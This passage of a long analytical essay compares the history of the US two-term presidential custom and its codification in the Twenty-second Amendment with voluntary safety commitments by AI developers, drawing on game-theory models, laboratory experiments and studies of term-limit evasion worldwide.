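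The historian Henry Steele Commager wrote that the amendment "slipped through" the legislatures "almost without notice". The first eighteen states did ratify it with very little debate, but legislators elsewhere argued about Roosevelt. The watchdog group CREW (2025) recounts that in Texas, where the state House approved the amendment by 122 to 22, some members called it "a slap at his memory". Max Smith, the Democrat who sponsored it there, replied that Roosevelt's and Truman's home states had ratified it. He admitted that southern states had hesitated because Democrats were in office.

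In Washington state, the Democratic speaker sent the measure to a committee his party controlled. According to CREW's *The nine states that did not ratify the 22nd Amendment*, the Republican floor leader tried twice to get a vote in the full House. He had some Democratic support, but the House voted down his first attempt and the speaker ruled the second out of order.

### Repair of a custom or revenge on Roosevelt

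Supporters of the amendment said they were restoring an old rule. The House committee's 1947 report, quoted in the Constitution Annotated's *Twenty-Second Amendment*, described a "well-defined custom" against more than two terms and proposed letting the people "set at rest this problem". According to CREW, Clinton Searle, an Illinois Republican, told his state's legislature that Roosevelt "overrode the unwritten law of our land" and that "we want to reestablish that law".

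The Heritage Foundation's essay, by Judge Chad Readler and Andy Nolan, supports this account. They find no openly partisan attacks on Roosevelt or Truman among the arguments for ratification, and they note that many states already limited their own governors' terms. They think the amendment is best understood as giving the two-term tradition legal effect.

The contrary view is that Republicans and conservative Democrats acted out of hostility to Roosevelt. *The Twenty-Second Amendment* (Stathis 1990) makes what Peabody and Gant call a strong case that the amendment came from a coalition of Republicans and southern Democrats who disliked Roosevelt's economic and civil rights policies. The southern Democrats also expected Truman to continue those policies. Another scholar, Louis Koenig, called the amendment "posthumous revenge", and Truman later blamed "Roosevelt haters".

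The votes support the partisan account. Not one Republican in either house opposed the amendment when it passed in February and March. Of the 3,272 Republican state legislators whose votes we know, only 83 (about 2.5%) voted against ratification. If members had judged the custom on its merits, at least a few Republicans in Congress would probably have opposed the amendment, as several had opposed a 1928 resolution supporting the custom. Republicans led the opposition to that resolution, which might have embarrassed a Republican president.

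The floor debate contains evidence of both partisan and principled motives. Karl Mundt, a Republican from South Dakota, said the proposal grew directly out of Roosevelt's third and fourth terms, and accused him of having "entrenched himself in power by use of patronage and the public purse". Senator Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia argued for a fixed limit on any president, "whoever he may be". But Revercomb was also a Republican, and a politician with a partisan motive would have good reason to argue from principle.

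Partisanship explains the Democratic votes less well. Southern conservatives had reasons to dislike Roosevelt, but John F. Kennedy, then a new Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, also voted for the amendment in 1947. As president in 1962, he said he did not regret his vote and that eight years was enough. Partisanship also does not easily explain why Republicans set the limit at two terms and exempted Truman, the one Democrat they could have barred immediately.

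Peabody and Gant decline to choose between the explanations because they think nobody can fully separate the motives. Even so, the Republican victory explains the timing and most of the votes. The custom explains why the limit was two terms, and it gave the amendment's supporters an argument that Democrats could accept, much as it had helped the opponents of Grant and Theodore Roosevelt.

### The law in use

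Republicans had pushed the amendment through, but the first three presidents it stopped from running again were also Republicans: Dwight Eisenhower, Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan. Eisenhower said in 1956 that the country "ought to be able to choose for its President anybody that it wants". A Senate subcommittee approved a repeal in 1959, but the campaign lost momentum after Eisenhower called for more careful thought. A group called Citizens for Nixon '76 sought repeal after the 1972 election, until the Watergate scandal ruined Nixon. In 1985 Reagan called the limit "ridiculous", but that attempt at repeal also failed. A repeal would have needed the same two-thirds and three-quarters majorities as the original amendment.

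Eisenhower is the president whose decision not to run again was most plausibly changed by the Twenty-second Amendment. He said in 1961 that he might have run for a third term if the Constitution had allowed it and he had foreseen Nixon's defeat in 1960. His son believed that he probably would have run. The political scientist James Sundquist doubts it, because Eisenhower had been seriously ill and thought that nobody over seventy should be president. Still, Eisenhower was otherwise eligible and popular enough to win. Without the amendment, only the two-term custom would have restrained him, and it had failed to restrain Roosevelt as recently as 1944.

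### The vice-presidential route

Eisenhower also drew attention to the gap in the amendment. At a press conference in January 1960 he told reporters, to laughter, that someone had asked whether he could run for vice president. Two weeks later he said that a Justice Department report had found it "absolutely legal". His attorney general, William Rogers, told Peabody and Gant in 1997 that he remembered no such report and thought the idea outrageous. However, the New York Times had reported in 1960 that Rogers gave Nixon the same advice. In July 1960 a congressman announced that he would nominate Eisenhower as Nixon's running mate, but nothing came of it.

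A party could nominate a twice-elected president for vice president and someone else for president. If they won and the new president resigned, the vice president would take over for the rest of the term. He would then be president again without having won a third presidential election, so the Twenty-second Amendment would not directly prevent this.

The obstacle is the Twelfth Amendment of 1804, which provides that nobody "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" can be vice president. The dispute is over whether a twice-elected president is ineligible for the office or has only lost the right to win it in another election. *The Twice and Future President Revisited* sorts the scholarship into three readings:

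- **Qualifications.** "Ineligible" refers to people who cannot serve as president by any means, such as someone under thirty-five. A twice-elected president can still serve, so he can be vice president. Peabody himself favours this view, as does Dan Coenen, who points out that Congress dropped the very words ("ineligible to hold the office") that would have settled the matter the other way.
- **Electability.** Akhil Amar and Eugene Volokh argue that in 1804 "eligible" meant roughly the same as "electable". A twice-elected president could not run for vice president. But a president could still appoint him if the vice presidency fell vacant, with Congress's approval, and he could then succeed to the higher office.
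- **Complete ineligibility.** Matthew Franck and others hold that someone who cannot win the presidency in the ordinary way is ineligible for it altogether, and so for the vice presidency too.

No court has decided the question. The drafting history supports Coenen, because Congress had broader language before it and chose something narrower, but the support is weaker than it first seems. Senators narrowed the text to protect vice presidents who unexpectedly succeeded to the presidency, and Peabody found no clear evidence that any of them wanted to let a two-term president return. He did find that many of them knew their wording left open other ways into the office.

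Vyas, in *No Third Term* (2026), offers some evidence of how the public understood the amendment at the time. When Arkansas ratified it in 1951, a New York Times headline and an Associated Press report both gave ten years as the most a president could serve. A twice-elected president who returned to office through the vice presidency could serve longer. But the reporters were probably adding two years of someone else's term to two full terms, and may never have thought of a former president returning as vice president.

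A former two-term president might also return to office from a post below the vice president in the line of succession, such as Speaker of the House. Neither amendment mentions these posts, and the Constitution Annotated leaves open whether a former two-term president could hold one and succeed to the presidency from it.

### Third-term talk in 2025 and 2026

These questions became more practical when Donald Trump, who had won the presidency in 2016, won it again in 2024. The Trump Organization was selling "Trump 2028" hats within the first hundred days of his second term. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Alan Dershowitz, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, had told Trump it was unclear whether a third term would be constitutional. *State Enforcement of the Twenty-Second Amendment*, by the law professor Quinn Yeargain, calls it an open question whether Trump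 will try for a third term, "though he professes to be serious about doing so".

Some argued that the limit covers only consecutive terms, so Trump, whose terms were four years apart, could run again. Theodore Roosevelt had said the same of the custom in 1912. Vyas shows that this argument fails for the amendment, because the text makes no such distinction and the Senate considered and rejected a limit on "successive" terms. Legislators of the time could write that kind of rule when they wanted one, as New Jersey did for governors in its new constitution in 1947, the same year it ratified the amendment. An Iowa newspaper wrote in 1947 that the proposal would have stopped both Grant in 1880 and Roosevelt in 1912. Vyas concedes that a few newspapers in 1951 described the limit as applying to successive terms, but found far more evidence against that reading.

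So codifying the custom closed one of its old loopholes, but the senators' wording of the law created a new one involving the vice presidency.

Yeargain raises the separate problem of who would enforce the amendment, which names no court or agency to keep an ineligible candidate off the ballot. States would be the obvious choice because they run presidential elections, but in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not exclude Trump under the Fourteenth Amendment's ban on officials who had engaged in insurrection. Yeargain argues that the ruling does not apply to term limits because the two amendments differ in text, context and required procedures. On this reading, states are free to act, and Yeargain thinks they should because nobody else is well placed to do it.

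No court has tested the argument. If it is wrong, a candidate might get onto the ballot in defiance of the written rule, and stopping him would again depend on parties and voters, as it did in 1940. A legal limit is still much stronger than the custom was, because a party that nominated an ineligible candidate would risk losing the whole election in court, which the Democrats did not risk in 1940.

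### The conditions for codification

Members of Congress had been proposing presidential term limits since the early republic, but in 1947 several conditions coincided for the first time. Some of these conditions also appear in other cases, such as the laws that followed Nixon's presidency, while others are inferred from this case alone.

| Condition | Evidence from the amendment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
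| A breach that nobody could deny | No limit passed both houses until a president had exceeded two terms | Also seen after Nixon |
| Opponents of the man who broke the custom controlled Congress | No action from 1940 to 1946; a proposal on the first day of the 1947 session | Also fits Gould's comparison of Nixon and Trump |
| Some support from the other party | Republicans were 33 votes short of two-thirds in the House and at least four short in the Senate | Follows from the rules for amendments; an ordinary law needs fewer votes |
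| The man who broke the custom was gone | Roosevelt died in 1945 | This case alone |
| The new rule spared the current officeholder | Congress exempted Truman; Gallup found more support for a limit that would start after the 1944 election | This case alone |
| The rule was easy to state and count | Congress took the number two from the custom | This case alone |
| Legislators already knew similar rules | Many states limited their governors' terms | This case alone |

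The evidence is strongest for control of Congress, because one can compare the years before and after it changed hands. But Roosevelt's death, the end of the war and the Republican victory all came within nineteen months, and any of them might have made an amendment easier to pass, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of party control.

The conditions drawn from this case alone have weaker support. Roosevelt's absence probably helped, but Congress can sometimes write a rule while the person who provoked it is still in office, since Nixon signed the 1974 law on withheld spending as president. No vote shows that the amendment would have failed without its exemption for the incumbent. Only the Gallup question of June 1944 suggests that exempting an incumbent won support, and it concerned Roosevelt, who was far more popular than Truman was by 1951.

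## Models and experiments on rules without legal penalties

Roosevelt's third term showed that a party and its voters can decline to enforce a custom, but one case can't show how large a penalty would have stopped him. Researchers can vary the penalty in a model while holding everything else fixed, and they can do something similar in experiments with real people and small sums of money. Constitutional lawyers have also argued since the nineteenth century about why officials obey rules that no court enforces.

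### Law and convention

Dicey classed a rule as law if courts would enforce it and as convention if they would not, regardless of how important it was or how faithfully politicians followed it. A British prime minister who stayed in office after losing a confidence vote in the House of Commons would break a convention, but no judge would remove him. Dicey called the question of why people obey such rules "by far the most perplexing" theoretical question in the subject, in a chapter that a law blog reposted as *The Sanction by Which the Conventions of the Constitution Are Enforced* (2012).

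Dicey argued that people obey conventions because anyone who breaks one will soon have to break a law as well. If a government went more than a year without summoning Parliament, the annual act authorising the army would lapse, and officers who kept enforcing discipline would be acting illegally. This explanation fails for the two-term custom, which Dicey used as an example of a convention, because Franklin Roosevelt served a third term without breaking any law.

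Ivor Jennings, a twentieth-century British constitutional lawyer, thought people obeyed conventions because breaking them caused political difficulties. *The Conventions of the Constitution* takes the same view. This explanation fits the American cases better, since Grant and Theodore Roosevelt both suffered politically for their failed attempts at a third term.

Jennings also proposed three questions for deciding whether a convention exists. Are there precedents? Did the people involved in them believe a rule bound them? Is there a good reason for the rule? Canada's Centre for Constitutional Studies gives a slightly looser version of the second question, in which it is enough that political actors ought to consider themselves bound.

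The two-term custom passed this test by 1928, though many of its precedents were weak. For an AI developer's promise, the easiest part of the test is showing a reason, since safety frameworks explain why they exist. Precedents are harder to find. A company sets one when it holds back a model that it would have released had it not felt bound by its promise. Publishing a promise does not set a precedent, even if several rivals publish similar ones.

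### Reinterpretation and open defiance

*How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) distinguishes three ways a custom can change. Politicians destroy it if they openly defy it and it ceases to exist, at least for a while. They "decompose" it if they keep claiming to follow it but interpret it so loosely that it restrains them less and less. Lawmakers displace it if they replace it with a written rule.

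Chafetz and Pozen argue that decomposition is much more common than destruction. Politicians expect criticism for breaking a custom, so they have good reason to describe whatever they do as consistent with it. Their opponents call the same conduct unprecedented, and usually nobody has the authority to settle the argument. One of their examples is the Senate filibuster, a way for a minority to block a vote. The custom of using it only as a last resort lost almost all its force without any senator having to reject it. By the early twenty-first century, senators used or threatened the filibuster routinely, while members of both parties still condemned its "excessive" use.

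Chafetz and Pozen infer that customs are rarely destroyed openly because scholars keep returning to the same example, Roosevelt's third term. That is suggestive, but scholars also borrow examples from one another. Chafetz and Pozen say they use their cases to illustrate types of change and have not done the historical work needed to prove that each custom existed and broke down.

Even Roosevelt's third term is a less clear example of a broken custom than its reputation suggests. Disputes over partial and interrupted terms had already made the custom unclear before 1940. Chafetz and Pozen add that people might have come to see his third term as an exception for economic distress and the threat of war, in which case the custom would have survived in a much weaker form. Whether Roosevelt's third term destroyed the custom therefore depends partly on how people later interpreted it.

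They also sort disputes over a custom by whether people disagree about what it forbids, whom it binds or when something else overrides it. The same disputes can arise over a safety framework, as these hypothetical examples show.

| Subject of the dispute | Two-term custom | A safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Does a term after a gap count? | How much risk is too much? |
| Whom or what it covers | Does it bind a vice president who inherited part of a term? | Does it cover models that only the company's own staff use? |
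| When it gives way | Does a war justify an exception? | Does a rival's progress justify an exception? |

Changes to a company's written framework are easier to trace than changes to an unwritten rule, because anyone can compare the framework's dated versions. However, the company can leave the wording unchanged and still become more lenient in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Chafetz and Pozen conclude that gradual reinterpretation can be more worrying than open defiance. One reason, suggested by the American history, is that opponents can campaign against an obvious breach. The Republicans of 1946 could point to Roosevelt's four election victories, but they would have found it much harder to write a party platform against a slow loosening of the custom.

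Why someone breaks a custom may matter too. Postema, in *Constitutional Norms*, distinguishes people who break a norm without meaning to challenge it from those who want to reform it and those who want to destroy it. Roosevelt, who cited an emergency, looks most like the first type. A developer that argues publicly that no company should pause alone is closer to a reformer, and its argument gives rivals a reason to abandon their own promises.

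### A president deciding whether to run

A simple model shows how a purely political penalty can restrain a president. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a president near the end of a second term values a third term at *B* = 10 and retirement at 0. A failed attempt costs *C* = 4 in lost reputation and influence, and *p* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The average payoff from running is

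*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), which here is 4/14, or about 29%. A president with a 20% chance of success would lose 1.2 on average by running, so he should retire, while one with a 50% chance would gain 3 on average and should run.

A custom can deter the president by lowering *p*, because party delegates and voters who believe in it will oppose him. It can also raise *C* if people remember him as someone who tried to hold on to power. If *C* were 10, he would need at least even odds of success.

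Roosevelt's behaviour in 1940 is consistent with this model. His popularity and the war in Europe raised his chance of winning. The arranged draft probably reduced what he would lose if he failed to get the nomination. If *C* were 1, a 9% chance of winning would be enough to justify an attempt. So a custom can fail even if nobody has changed their mind about whether it is a good rule.

A legal limit makes *p*, the chance of evading it, very small if somebody enforces it. But even a small chance may be worth taking if failure has almost no consequences, so a legal limit works best when trying to evade it is also embarrassing or expensive.

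The model leaves out principle. A president like Jefferson might put no value on a third term. It also treats the party's behavior as part of the odds, although party leaders decide for themselves whether to enforce the custom.

### Rival firms deciding whether to race

For AI developers the better model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Take two firms that decide in each round whether to restrain themselves or race. The payoffs, again invented, are as follows:

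- *R* = 3 for each firm if both restrain themselves;
- *P* = 1 for each if both race;
- *T* = 5 for a firm that races while the other restrains itself;
- *S* = −4 for the firm that restrains itself while the other races.

In a single round, racing gives a firm a higher payoff whatever the other firm does. Restraint can survive only if the firms care enough about later rounds. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to a payoff one round later. With *δ* = 0.6, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 6 now.

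Suppose each firm restrains itself until the other races, and then races in every later round. If both keep to restraint, each earns *R* in every round, which has a total present value of *R*/(1 − *δ*). A firm that races first earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these numbers the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If the reward for racing alone rises to *T* = 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. A firm with *δ* = 0.6 gets 7.5 from lasting restraint. Racing gives it 6.5 when *T* is 5, so it keeps its promise. When *T* is 9, racing gives it 10.5, so it breaks its promise even though its patience hasn't changed.

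The weight a firm gives to future profits also depends on whether it expects the competition to continue. Suppose a firm would value next year's profits at 90% of this year's, but sees a 20% chance that someone wins the race for good before then. Its *δ* is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is too low for restraint if *T* is 9. A firm that believes a decisive lead is possible therefore has less reason to hold back, because it expects racing to be more profitable and rivals to have less time to retaliate.

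A high enough *δ* makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing in every round is also stable, because no firm wants to be the only one holding back. Which outcome occurs depends on how much firms trust each other, and *S* affects how much trust they need. With *T* = 5 and *δ* = 0.6, a firm gains 1 by choosing restraint if its rival does the same, but loses 5 if the rival races from the start. It should choose restraint only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too. With *δ* = 0.8, it needs to be only about 45% sure.

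### Successors and rivals

The two models differ most in what happens to someone who keeps the rule. Only one person holds the presidency at a time, so a president who retires after two terms is not overtaken by a rival who ignored the limit and is still in office. His loss is the same whether or not later presidents respect the custom. If a developer pauses, a competitor may take its customers and staff, or train the dangerous model anyway. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

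If one breach ends a restraint for everyone, as predicted, it may do so faster among companies than the presidential history suggests. A president who breaks a custom and wins shows his successors that the penalty is small, but the next one may not be able to try for eight years, and Congress had time to act in between. A developer that races changes its rivals' position at once, because in the model the payoff for those still holding back falls from 3 to −4.

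The Democratic Party of 1940 is a closer parallel to a developer than Roosevelt is. If it had enforced the custom, it would have given up its strongest candidate and might have lost the White House to the Republicans, who had no two-term president to give up. It faced the same temptation as a company that might lose the market to a competitor by keeping a safety promise.

A company's position is sometimes better than the model assumes. Some customers may prefer a cautious supplier, and a firm that is well ahead can pause briefly without losing its lead. Both would raise *S*, and if *S* rose far enough, a company's restraint would no longer depend on what its rivals did. The model shows which facts matter but does not measure the real payoffs.

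### Limits that people can count

Retaliation in this model also requires each firm to notice when the other starts racing. If noticing takes two rounds, the firm that races first collects *T* twice, and the threshold becomes the square root of the earlier figure.

| Payoff from racing alone | *δ* needed if rivals notice after one round | *δ* needed if they notice after two |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
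| *T* = 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

A two-term limit makes a breach obvious. Every delegate and voter could count Roosevelt's terms, and each knew that the others could too. That makes it easier for people to punish a breach together, because nobody has to persuade the others that it happened. Inherited terms made some cases hard to judge, but three full terms clearly exceeded the limit.

"Acceptable risk" has no such number. Two competent engineers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and the company usually has more information than its critics. Each release can also be slightly riskier than the last without any one clearly breaking the rule. Much the same happened to the custom against "excessive" filibusters.

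Developers could make some of their promises easier to check by stating them in numbers. If a company promised to publish a test report at least 30 days before releasing a model, for example, there would be little room to argue about whether it had complied. But a numerical rule may measure the wrong thing, because the company could publish the report on time and then release a dangerous model.

### Punishment in groups of four

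*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on whether people will enforce a rule themselves. Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 University of Zurich students from many fields other than economics and put them into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common project. Each token given paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver.

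Each token given returned 1.6 tokens to the group, but the giver lost 0.6. If all four students gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. A student who kept all 20 while the other three gave everything ended with 44, and one who gave everything while the others gave nothing ended with 8. The temptation to keep tokens therefore has the same structure as the temptation in the model of rival firms.

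Every student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and in some sessions the punishment rounds came first. In those rounds, students saw what each group member had given and could pay to reduce any member's earnings. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings from the round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while others had new members each round.

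| Groups | Average given in the last round without punishment | Average given in the last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New members each round | 1.9 of 20 tokens | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

A purely selfish player would never pay to punish anyone in this experiment, because punishing brought the punisher no reliable gain. Students punished others anyway, and they punished the people who gave least the most. In the fixed groups, players who were punished after giving less than the full amount gave more in the next round 89% of the time. Giving fell as soon as the experimenters removed the option to punish.

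Groups earned less with punishment than without it in the early rounds, and those with changing members earned more with it only in the last two. By the final round, earnings with punishment were about 20% higher in fixed groups and 10% higher in the others. Two of the ten fixed groups never got close to full cooperation.

These results support part of Jennings's view, since rules can hold without courts if other people are willing to punish violations. They give less support to the kind of retaliation in the model of rival firms. Fehr and Gächter (1999) explain in a longer working paper with the same title that, in the rounds without punishment, cooperative players could respond to selfish ones only by giving less themselves. Cooperation then collapsed. The experiment does not fully test the model, because the students knew the game would end after ten rounds, and selfish players have no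 reason to cooperate at any point in a game with a known end.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, offer an explanation for the usual decline in contributions. Many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less. If everyone tries to stay slightly below the average, the average keeps falling, even if nobody set out to exploit the group. Safety standards could decline in the same way if each developer aimed to be slightly less careful than its competitors, although the experiment did not involve companies.

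Voters and party delegates resemble the Zurich students more than companies do, because they are individuals and some will accept a small loss to punish behaviour they think unfair. A company's managers would have to spend its money to punish a rival and then explain the spending to investors. They also have few legal ways to punish a rival precisely. Customers, employees and governments are more likely to punish a company, but their decisions depend on prices, careers and alliances, which the laboratory experiment did not include.

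Enforcement was easier in the laboratory for two other reasons. Everyone saw the exact contributions immediately, and students who kept their tokens gained no power for the next round. A developer that races might become richer and more useful to governments, and so harder to punish. But Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented players from building individual reputations. Companies and states have reputations to protect, so the experiment may understate how well they can cooperate.

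### What people will do openly after an election

A rule that depends on other people's disapproval can weaken quickly if they seem to disapprove less than everyone thought. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested this with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Half the participants learned only that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half learned only that Hillary Clinton had won the county containing the city.

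The researchers then offered everyone an extra dollar to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity and led the rest to think that other people in the area might see their decisions.

| What participants learned | Donated when promised anonymity | Donated when they expected others to see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
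| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump had almost no effect on private donations, so it doesn't seem to have changed what people thought about immigration, but it removed their reluctance to donate openly. Participants who heard the news estimated that about 50% of Pittsburgh voters held anti-immigration views, while the other group estimated 43%. The researchers asked for these estimates after the donation and warn that this might have affected the answers.

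A second experiment looked at the people who do the punishing. The researchers asked 1,830 Democrats to divide two dollars between themselves and someone who had made the donation. The Democrats gave more to a public donor from an area Trump had won than to one from an area Clinton had won, but the election result made no such difference for private donors. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute this to social pressure. Where anti-immigration views seem popular, a person might donate publicly just to fit in, so the donation reveals less about what he really believes.

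The closest counterpart to this news in the history of the two-term custom is the election of 1940, from which politicians learned that most voters would accept a third term in those circumstances. The Gallup polls of 1944 showed that the election was a poor guide to what voters thought of the rule. A successful breach can therefore make a custom look less popular than it is.

A developer that drops a promise and keeps its customers and staff gives its rivals similar information about the likely penalty. The experiment with Democrats suggests that observers may also be more forgiving if they think the company acted under pressure from competitors. Both comparisons are loose, since an individual's small donation is very different from a board's decision. The experiment also did not include a powerful person breaking a rule. Bursztyn and colleagues treat that as a separate mechanism, which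 other scholars have documented among Genoese merchants and modern diamond traders. In those cases, powerful people changed the norms by refusing to honour the system of rewards and punishments that supported them.

### A small fine for late parents

Codification adds a legal penalty to a rule that people had kept for other reasons. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that a penalty can make people break a rule more often, contrary to the usual expectation. They studied private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to wait with their children. Parents arrived late more often at centres that introduced a fine.

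The researchers counted late pick-ups at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then less than three dollars, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres removed the fine without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
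|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled when day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini think parents learned from the fine how the centres would respond to lateness. Before the fine, nobody had told them what would happen if they were late too often, and they might have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The fine suggested that a small payment was the worst that would happen, and parents still believed this after the centres withdrew it.

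Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, describe a related idea from the original study, that people may come to see a prohibited act as a service they can buy. The two explanations have different implications for lawmakers. If parents had learned that the penalty was mild, threatening harsher measures for repeated lateness might have solved the problem. If they had stopped feeling guilty, the threat might have made them punctual without restoring their sense of obligation.

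The quality of the data is disputed. In 2005, Econlib quoted the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein complaining that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded with *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which covered ten centres over 18 weeks. This time the managers agreed to let Rubinstein phone them. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among the families who had been late most often at the start.

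The second study addresses some of the criticism, but it comes from the same researchers and the same kind of setting. In online surveys, by contrast, respondents who imagined themselves as parents at such a centre said they would be late less often if there were a fine and would return to their earlier behaviour when it ended. Surveys about reporting income for tax produced similar results. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that small fines generally backfire.

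Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept every parent punctual. For a company, the important comparison is between the expected fine and the profit from breaking the rule. If a release would earn a developer $500 million and the expected fine were $5 million, the fine would be an ordinary business expense. Companies may be quicker than parents to treat a fine as a price, since they employ people to make such calculations. But a regulator can raise the penalty for repeated violations or order a company to stop, neither of which the parents in Haifa faced.

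The Twenty-second Amendment avoids this problem because it sets no fine that a president could pay to be elected a third time. A law requiring a developer to withhold an unsafe model would resemble the amendment if a court or regulator could stop the release. If the only consequence were a payment afterwards, the law would be closer to the day-care fine.

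## Other restraints that were broken, and what followed

No American president has won a third election since the Twenty-second Amendment took effect, but one country's record can't show how well written term limits work in general. Many other countries also limit their presidents' terms, and two groups of scholars have counted how often leaders got around those limits.

### Presidents at the end of their last term

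*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) matched constitutional texts with a database of world leaders since 1875 and found 352 leaders who were still in office when their permitted time ran out. Of these, 89 (25%) tried to stay longer and 71 succeeded.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, listed every occasion from 2000 to August 2018 on which a president reached a constitutional term limit. They found 234 occasions in 106 countries. Presidents tried to get around the limit on 60 of them, or about 26%, and succeeded on 40. The article's summary, however, gives the share of attempts as one-third.

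| Method | Attempts since 1875 (Ginsburg and colleagues) | Successes | Attempts from 2000 to 2018 (Versteeg and colleagues) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 29 | 40 | 25 |
| Replace the constitution | 29 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspend the constitution or stage a coup | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the limit, or method unclear | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Have the limit reinterpreted, usually by a court | not counted | not counted | 6 | 5 |
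| Install a successor whom the old president controls | not counted | not counted | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | not counted | not counted | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 71 | 60 | 40 |

The two studies overlap in the 2000s, so some leaders appear in both. Versteeg and colleagues left out Donald Trump's jokes about staying on, but they counted a proposal that never reached a vote as an attempt if the president had taken concrete steps and the plan had caused serious unrest.

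Most of the presidents in the newer study tried to amend the constitution, which makes their actions revisions rather than breaches. None ignored it outright. Paul Kagame's amendment of Rwanda's constitution resembled Roosevelt's arranged draft of 1940. In 2015 about 3.6 million of Rwanda's roughly six million voters signed petitions asking Parliament to let him run again. Kagame did not say whether he wanted to run until voters had approved the amendment. He then told them, "You requested me to lead the country again after 2017."

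The success rates overstate a typical president's chances, because those who expect to fail often don't try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay on but hadn't tried because he knew it would not work. Versteeg and colleagues think the most powerful presidents also ask for the most, which would explain why all 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term failed.

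Written limits hold much better in democracies. Ginsburg and colleagues found that 15 of the 160 leaders who had taken office in a democracy overstayed (9%), compared with 56 of the 192 other leaders (29%). They can't say why, but voters and other politicians may enforce the limits, or democracies may choose leaders who are less inclined to break them.

Courts rarely stopped presidents from evading term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* credits popular resistance with defeating the great majority of the failed attempts since 2000. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for an amendment the day before Parliament was due to receive it, because he realised it might lose. The only court to stop a president was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which prevented Álvaro Uribe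 from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's constitutional court tried to stop President Mamadou Tandja, but he stayed in office until the army overthrew him. Courts helped the president in about 30% of the successful attempts.

So even a written limit depends heavily on political sanctions. One successful defence may make the next easier. Mass protests stopped a Costa Rican president from overstaying in 1889, and only one president there has overstayed since, by amending the constitution. The Philippines has defeated every attempt to overstay since a popular uprising removed Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. In Venezuela, which had no effective enforcement, five leaders overstayed in the forty years before 1913.

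In 1938 Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, cited the American custom as his reason for not running again and let his vice president take over. He took the presidency back in 1942, after Roosevelt had won a third term. Roosevelt's example may have given him little more than an excuse, since Trujillo was a dictator who later handed the office to his brother.

A weaker term limit may be easier to enforce. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for one term than a permanent ban, because they can hope to return. Theodore Roosevelt thought the American custom allowed such a return, but the Twenty-second Amendment rules out a return after two terms.

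These two studies show that written term limits usually bind presidents in democracies but often fail to bind powerful presidents elsewhere. Neither includes a comparison group of presidents restrained only by custom, so they can't show how much difference it makes to write the limit down.

Individual cases are a better guide to what happens after somebody breaks an unwritten or voluntary restraint. The four below come from British politics, nuclear weapons, alcohol advertising and the chemical industry. They were chosen because their outcomes differed, so they can't show how often a broken restraint becomes law.

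### The House of Lords and the budget of 1909

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, had the legal power to reject any bill. By convention it did not reject the government's budget, and had not done so for more than two centuries. It had come close in 1860, when it rejected a bill to abolish the tax on paper. The next year the government put all its tax proposals into a single bill, so the Lords had to accept or reject them together.

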